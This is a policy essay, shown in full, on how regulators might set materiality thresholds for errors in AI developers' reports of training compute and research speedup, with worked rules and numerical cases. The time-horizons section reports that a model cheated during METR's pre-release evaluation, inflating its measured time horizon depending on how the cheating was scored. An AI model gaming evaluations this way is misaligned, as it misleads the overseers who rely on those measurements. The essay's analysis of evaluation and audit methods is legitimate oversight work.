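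The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 40 percent and someone who put it at 1 percent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they had meant. METR thought this could push answers toward lower risk, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

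Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". By an auditor's standards this was a misstatement. The correct count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50 percent and one who had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and wrote an updated review without the objection.

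METR found that Anthropic's other summaries of the survey and of its monitoring for signs of acceleration were generally consistent with what the company had told METR privately. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons Anthropic had not given. In its own tests, METR had found the model incapable of such research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field.

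Anthropic had assumed, without an explicit argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons. METR lacked the expertise to investigate this assumption and could not confirm it. METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large speedup. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could accelerate enormously without any model replacing a researcher.

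Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could have removed sensitive passages from METR's review or vetoed its publication, which a company can't do to its auditor's opinion. Anthropic did neither. A figure for research speedup can also be out of date before anyone has checked it. METR began the review on 6 March and finished on 27 April, by which point Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

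### Time horizons

METR's tests provide evidence that does not depend on what a company's staff believe. METR expresses the results as a time horizon. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours.

An evaluation's result can depend more on the scoring than on the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes cheated. An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure or a success, or discard it. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model and the set of tasks were the same.

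In March 2026 METR also corrected its calculation, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Auditors of company accounts would consider that a large error, but it is small compared with the effect of the scoring rule, so a reader who doesn't know the rule gains little from the correction.

A model's time horizon doesn't determine how much it speeds up research, because the speedup also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a company gives ten eight-hour tasks to a model with an eight-hour time horizon. The model completes five, but the company doesn't know which, so a person has to check all ten and do the other five by hand. If each check takes two hours, the company needs 60 hours of human work instead of 80, a speedup of 1.33x. If each check takes five hours, it needs 90 hours, 10 more than without the model.

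## What size of error should count as material to a regulator?

Nobody appears to have published a materiality level for AI compute or research speedup. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) comes closest by suggesting that regulators or standards bodies publish "tolerable error margins" for developers' estimates, but it gives no number. Erben and colleagues also want reporting standards to allow for some error, but they don't give a percentage either.

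Some published percentages that look like materiality levels have other purposes. The European Commission's 30 percent limits uncertainty, and the Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent covers deliberate simplifications. The Commission also has a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission seems to think that smaller additions rarely change a model much, which would support a generous tolerance for errors. But DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was a small addition that had a large effect on mathematics scores.

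The rules, cases and calculations below are therefore original reasoning, not a summary of published proposals, and the percentages in them are illustrative.

### Which decisions depend on the figures?

Materiality depends on the reader's decision, so the error a regulator can tolerate depends on how it uses the figure. Regulators will mostly compare a developer's figure with a trigger, with the developer's earlier figures, or with other developers' figures.

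This reasoning applies only to honest errors. As in company accounts, a small deliberate error can be material whatever the figure is used for.

The list of comparisons fits most of regulators' current and possible uses of compute. The EU and California use triggers. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means comparing developers. They would review the trigger twice a year as models grow. The list fits less well when a regulator is deciding whether to require human involvement in AI research. The regulator would look at the speedup, but probably also at incidents and how often people check the AI's work. An error in the speedup would matter less if the other evidence already pointed one way.

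An error in one developer's compute figure can also change which other developers face duties. Erben and colleagues discuss a trigger that moves with the industry, for example a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that were the largest run, the trigger would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the true amount were 6 × 10^26, the trigger should have been 6 × 10^25, and developers with models between the two triggers would wrongly face duties.

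The tolerable error differs greatly between uses. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP has passed the EU's trigger of 10^25 FLOP if the true amount is just over 11 percent higher. One that reports 3 × 10^25 is above the trigger even if the true amount is half that. In a ranking, the tolerable error depends on the gap to the next model. If 20 models lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in equal percentage steps, each has about 13 percent more compute than the one below it. An error of 20 percent then moves a model by one or two places. This affects a regulator that supervises the top ten only if the model is close to tenth place.

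### Errors as days of growth

For trends, it helps to convert a percentage error into time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The number of days that compute takes to grow by the size of an error is:

days = 365 × ln(1 + error) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

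Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an error of 5 percent is written as 0.05. The table shows the results for several growth rates. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the current rate is 4x to 6x.

| Error | 3.6x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 6 days | 5 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 5 percent | 14 days | 13 days | 11 days | 10 days |
| 20 percent | 52 days | 48 days | 41 days | 37 days |
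| 30 percent | 75 days | 69 days | 60 days | 53 days |

The 3.6x column shows what could happen if growth slows. Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year, and sees economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, a limit they would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could respond by adding chips faster.

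At the current rate of growth, a regulator that accepts a 5 percent error may be wrong by 11 days about when a developer reached a given scale. An 11-day error matters little for a policy that takes a year to write. A 30 percent error corresponds to about two months, a third of the time between the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend.

The faster a figure grows, the less time it takes to grow by the size of a given error. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running finished models to write code for its own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. At that pace, a 30 percent error equals about 10 days of growth, and an error by a factor of two equals less than a month. If an auditor spent weeks narrowing such an error, the figure would be out of date by the time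 they finished.

The conversion doesn't help with triggers. Eleven days of growth can still separate a model that has legal duties from one that has none.

### Biased figures and broken trends

A developer that makes the same percentage error every year still reports the right growth rate. If its true training compute is 1, 5 and 25 × 10^25 FLOP over three successive years and it always reports 20 percent too little, its figures are 0.8, 4 and 20 × 10^25 FLOP, which also grow fivefold each year. But a regulator who used those figures to judge when the developer passed a certain scale would be about 51 days late.

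Errors that vary from year to year do affect the trend. If one year's figure is 30 percent too low and the next is 30 percent too high, true growth of 5x looks like 9.3x. If the errors are reversed, it looks like 2.7x. Either way, the regulator can see that compute grew a lot. If true growth is only 1.2x, the same errors could produce a reported change anywhere from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of more than 120 percent, and the figures would be useless for following the trend.

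A change in counting rules can mislead a regulator in the same way as an error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run as 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP because of recomputation. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) do not require developers to count recomputation but, read literally, let them include it one year and leave it out the next.

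Suppose a developer's training compute, excluding recomputation, rises from 4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP from one year to the next, and recomputation adds 50 percent to each figure. If the developer counts recomputation only in the first year, it reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP both times and shows no growth. If its compute instead stayed at 4 × 10^25 FLOP and it counted recomputation only in the second year, it would report 50 percent growth that never happened. Each figure would comply with the rules, so an auditor who checked the years separately would find nothing wrong.

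Medicine offers an even larger example. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI products that write up doctors' consultations. The share of notes flagged as defective rose from 28 to 97 percent when only the review standard changed. A hospital comparing this year's rate with last year's would first need to know whether reviewers used the same standard in both years.

A developer that changes its counting rule should report compute under both the old and new rules in the year of the change, so that readers can connect the two series. Listing the compute for each activity separately, as Casper and colleagues recommend, also helps because readers can then see which items were added or removed. A regulator should treat an undisclosed change of counting rule as material even when the new rule is better.

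### Four rules and four cases

A regulator could set the tolerance in at least four ways:

- Under a flat rule, any error above 5 percent of the reported figure is material.
- Under a tiered rule, the level is 20 percent for developers whose largest model is below 10^25 FLOP, 10 percent up to 10^26 and 5 percent above that.
- Under a trigger test, an error is material if the reported and correct figures lie on different sides of a legal trigger. The triggers here are the EU's 10^25, California's 10^26 and an imaginary 2x for research speedup, taken from Anthropic's own threshold.
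- Under a cause-based rule, measurement uncertainty may account for an error of up to 30 percent in compute or 25 percent in speedup. A known mistake or an undisclosed change of counting rule is material at any size.

The table applies these rules to two compute figures and two speedups, all understated. For the tiered rule, the developer reporting 1.9x is assumed to be in the top tier and the one reporting 1.1x in the middle tier. Percentages are of the reported figure.

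| Reported | Correct | Error | Flat rule | Tiered rule | Trigger test | Cause-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP | 17 percent | Material | Not material | Material | Depends on cause |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 percent | Material | Material | Not material | Depends on cause |
| 1.9x | 2.1x | 11 percent | Material | Material | Material | Depends on cause |
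| 1.1x | 1.2x | 9 percent | Material | Not material | Not material | Depends on cause |

The flat rule is simple, but it gives the same answer in all four cases, and only two of the errors change a duty. It can also miss errors that do change one. If a developer reports 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the correct figure is 1.01 × 10^25, the error is 3 percent. It would not count as material under the flat rule, and the developer would avoid the EU's duties for models that pose systemic risk.

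The tiered rule reasonably assumes that larger models deserve closer attention and that larger developers can afford better measurement. The example uses looser levels than the 5 and 2 percent in the EU's emissions rules, because with those levels the tiered rule would give the same results here as the flat rule. The rule's weakness is that a developer can choose its own tier. Reporting 9 × 10^24 FLOP keeps the developer in the 20 percent tier, where its error is immaterial, although its correct figure belongs in the 10 percent tier, where the error would be material.

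The emissions rules prevent this by using an average from earlier years. Training compute for AI grows so fast that such an average would soon be far too low. A regulator could instead assign tiers by a developer's total computing capacity, which outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity for five of the largest developers.

The trigger test is the only one of the four based directly on whether the error changes a duty. But under this test, the 6 × 10^25 FLOP missing from the report of 3 × 10^26 is immaterial, even though it would be enough to train six models at the EU's trigger. The result also depends on whose trigger the regulator uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, which range from 10^22 FLOP, where licensing or monitoring would start,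 to 10^27, above which training would be illegal. If the EU raised its own trigger to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the error in the report of 9 × 10^24 would no longer be material under this test.

Casper and colleagues would add a trigger for development cost, so that the compute and cost triggers could back each other up. A developer that undercounted its compute might still exceed the cost threshold, and an auditor can check costs against invoices.

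The cause-based rule can't be applied until someone finds out why the figure is wrong. If the developer that reported 3 × 10^26 FLOP estimated its chips' utilisation at 40 percent, and a better measurement later showed 48 percent, uncertainty explains the whole error. If it instead left out a data centre, it made a mistake and has to correct the report. Developers would therefore have a reason to blame uncertainty. An auditor can check their explanation against logs and messages from the time of the run. Employees may know more, which is one reason for the protected whistleblower channels that Erben and colleagues recommend.

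Combining the cause-based rule with the trigger test would fix the main weakness of each. The developer would correct every known mistake and report its best estimate with a range. If the range included a trigger, the developer would have to measure more precisely or accept the duties. For example, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30 percent margin has a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the EU's trigger. To avoid the duties, it would have to show that the true amount is at most 11 percent higher than its estimate. A developer that reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP could keep its 30 percent margin because its range includes no trigger.

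With a 25 percent margin, a reported 1.9x could be anything from about 1.4x to 2.4x, so this developer would also have to provide better evidence or accept the duties. A reported 1.1x would be below 1.4x even at the top of its range, well short of 2x.

### Speedup or uplift as the base

The error in the 1.1x report is 9 percent of the speedup but 100 percent of the uplift. AI added 0.2 to the pace of research, and the developer reported 0.1. Under the tiered rule's 10 percent level, the error is immaterial if the regulator measures it against the speedup and very material if it measures it against the uplift. In the 1.9x report, the error is 11 percent of the speedup and 22 percent of the uplift. The choice matters less at high speedups. If a developer reports 5x and the correct figure is 5.5x, the error is 10 percent of the speedup and 12.5 percent of the uplift.

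Data on a different kind of speedup show the same effect. *KernelAudit* (2026) retested AI-written code for graphics chips. For 68 programs from one collection, the median speedup was 1.143x in the original claims and 1.051x in the new tests. The new median is 8 percent lower as a speedup and 64 percent lower as an uplift. The difference doesn't prove the original claims were too high, because the hardware and test conditions differed.

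At low speedups, nobody could measure uplift accurately enough to use it as the base for a materiality threshold, though it seems the natural choice for a regulator who wants to know what AI contributes. Five percent of an uplift of 0.1 is 0.005, so a developer that reported a 1.1x speedup would have to show that the correct figure was between 1.095x and 1.105x.

The regulator might also care about how long research takes. Research that takes a year without AI takes 304 days at a 1.2x speedup and 332 days at 1.1x, so reporting 1.2x as 1.1x makes the estimated completion date 28 days too late. Reporting 2.1x as 1.9x is a larger error in speedup, but it moves the date by only 18 days, from 174 days to 192. If the regulator instead asks how much research a developer does in a year, the second error matters more, because it leaves out 0.2 years' worth of research and the first leaves out 0.1.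 A regulator worried about when a particular dangerous capability will arrive should use the completion date.

Setting the threshold as a fixed amount avoids the choice between speedup and uplift, because an error is the same size in both. If the threshold is 0.2, the error in the 1.9x report would be right at the threshold and the error in the 1.1x report would be half of it. A fixed amount can't make the figures more accurate, though. A developer with a speedup of 1.7x and an uncertainty of 25 percent could be off by more than 0.4 in either direction.

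The base also affects trends, because a constant percentage error preserves the trend only in the figure it applies to. Suppose a developer's speedup rises from 1.2x to 1.5x, and its staff overstate it by a quarter each time. The developer reports a rise from 1.5x to about 1.9x, which is the correct 25 percent increase. But the true uplift rose by 150 percent, from 0.2 to 0.5, while the reported uplift rose by only 75 percent, from 0.5 to 0.875.

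### Should understatement be judged more strictly?

The case for treating understatement more strictly than overstatement is strongest near a compute trigger, because developers gain by staying below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes legal ways to do so, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under-reporting is illegal but cheaper. Understatement also has worse consequences, since it may leave a dangerous model unassessed, whereas overstatement may lead to an unnecessary risk assessment.

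A regulator can put numbers on this. If missing a model above the trigger does four times as much harm as supervising one below it, the regulator should treat a model as above the trigger once the probability exceeds 1 in 5:

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2

Suppose again that a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If its 30 percent margin is a 95 percent range and errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true amount exceeds 10^25 is about 23 percent, and the regulator should apply the duties. If the developer narrows its margin to 10 percent, the probability falls below 2 percent and the regulator need not apply them. The four-to-one ratio is a political judgement, but it is better to state it openly than to leave it implicit in a percentage.

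Overstatement can also do harm. If duties start at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, a leading developer that overstates the compute for its largest model raises the threshold and may free its smaller models from those duties. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could disclose information strategically to do this. Chan and colleagues worry that rapid AI progress could push policymakers toward hasty measures, such as overly broad restrictions, and an exaggerated report of research speedup could have the same effect.

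A developer may want to report a high speedup to investors and a low one to regulators. Staff surveys tend to produce high figures. A regulator could require developers to explain any difference between the figures they give investors and those they file.

If regulators punished only understatement, careful developers would add a safety margin to their figures. One might add 5 percent and another 25, so their figures would no longer be comparable. It seems better for regulators to require each developer's best estimate and range, and to apply the extra caution themselves when deciding whether a developer has reached a trigger. Trends and rankings would then rest on unbiased figures.

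### Can such a rule work?

One objection to a flat 5 percent rule is that an auditor cannot verify a figure more precisely than anyone can measure it. If a developer and an auditor each estimate compute honestly, and each estimate has a 95 percent range of plus or minus 30 percent, their results will differ by more than 5 percent about four times in five. The rule would therefore cause frequent disputes between honest parties. Even under a 30 percent rule, about one honest pair in six would disagree. In addition, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them.

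This objection defeats the flat rule for research speedup, and for compute whenever the auditor has to rely on estimates. It weakens the cause-based rule less, because an auditor who doesn't know the true total can still check whether the developer counted all its chips and used the same method as last year. For some figures, no single number is reliable enough to report. *KernelAudit* checked its measurements for noise and withheld the speedup for 394 of 577 programs. A regulator could likewise let a developer report "between 1x and 2x" when its evidence supports nothing narrower.

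The opposite objection is that a wide margin invites understatement. A developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24 and point to its 30 percent margin. Requiring the best estimate makes this a misstatement, but the auditor still has to notice it. Repeated reports make that easier. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the regulator before training, when training is complete and when the model is final. If honest forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of ten low ones in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so they would be suspicious even if each was within the margin. The regulator would first need to rule out a common cause, such as training runs that routinely take longer than planned.

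Another objection is that regulators have not said what they would decide, so nobody can derive a tolerance from their decisions. This is largely true of research speedup, for which no law sets a trigger. It is also partly true of compute, because which errors matter would depend on the answers to questions that Erben and colleagues raise about the EU's trigger. They ask whether it is meant to give early warning of new capabilities or to catch every model at a certain level of capability, and how many models the authorities can evaluate.

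A regulator can remove this obstacle by saying what it will use a figure for. Until it does, developers can still follow much of the cause-based rule. They can correct mistakes, disclose changes of counting rule and report the range with the estimate without knowing what decision the figure will inform. If a legislature later sets a trigger for speedup at 1.5x or 3x, the regulator can apply it to reports it already has.

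### Should the level be public?

*Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) reports that the UK's FRC was the first auditing standard-setter to require auditors to disclose their materiality levels. Companies can exploit a published level, and the flat rule would make this easy for AI developers. A developer whose correct figure is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.95 × 10^24. The error, 4.5 percent of the reported figure, would be below the materiality level, and the reported figure would be below the EU's trigger of 10^25 FLOP.

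Keeping the threshold secret would not help for long, because developers would learn roughly where it was from the corrections their auditors requested. New developers would be at a disadvantage because they would not yet have received any requests.

Combining the cause-based rule with the trigger test is safer to publish. The combination tells developers how much uncertainty they may have, but doesn't let them leave any known error uncorrected. A developer that knows the margin for compute is 30 percent still has to correct a 2 percent mistake when it finds one, and gains nothing from a wide range near a trigger. The regulator can keep confidential which training runs or chip records the auditor will sample.
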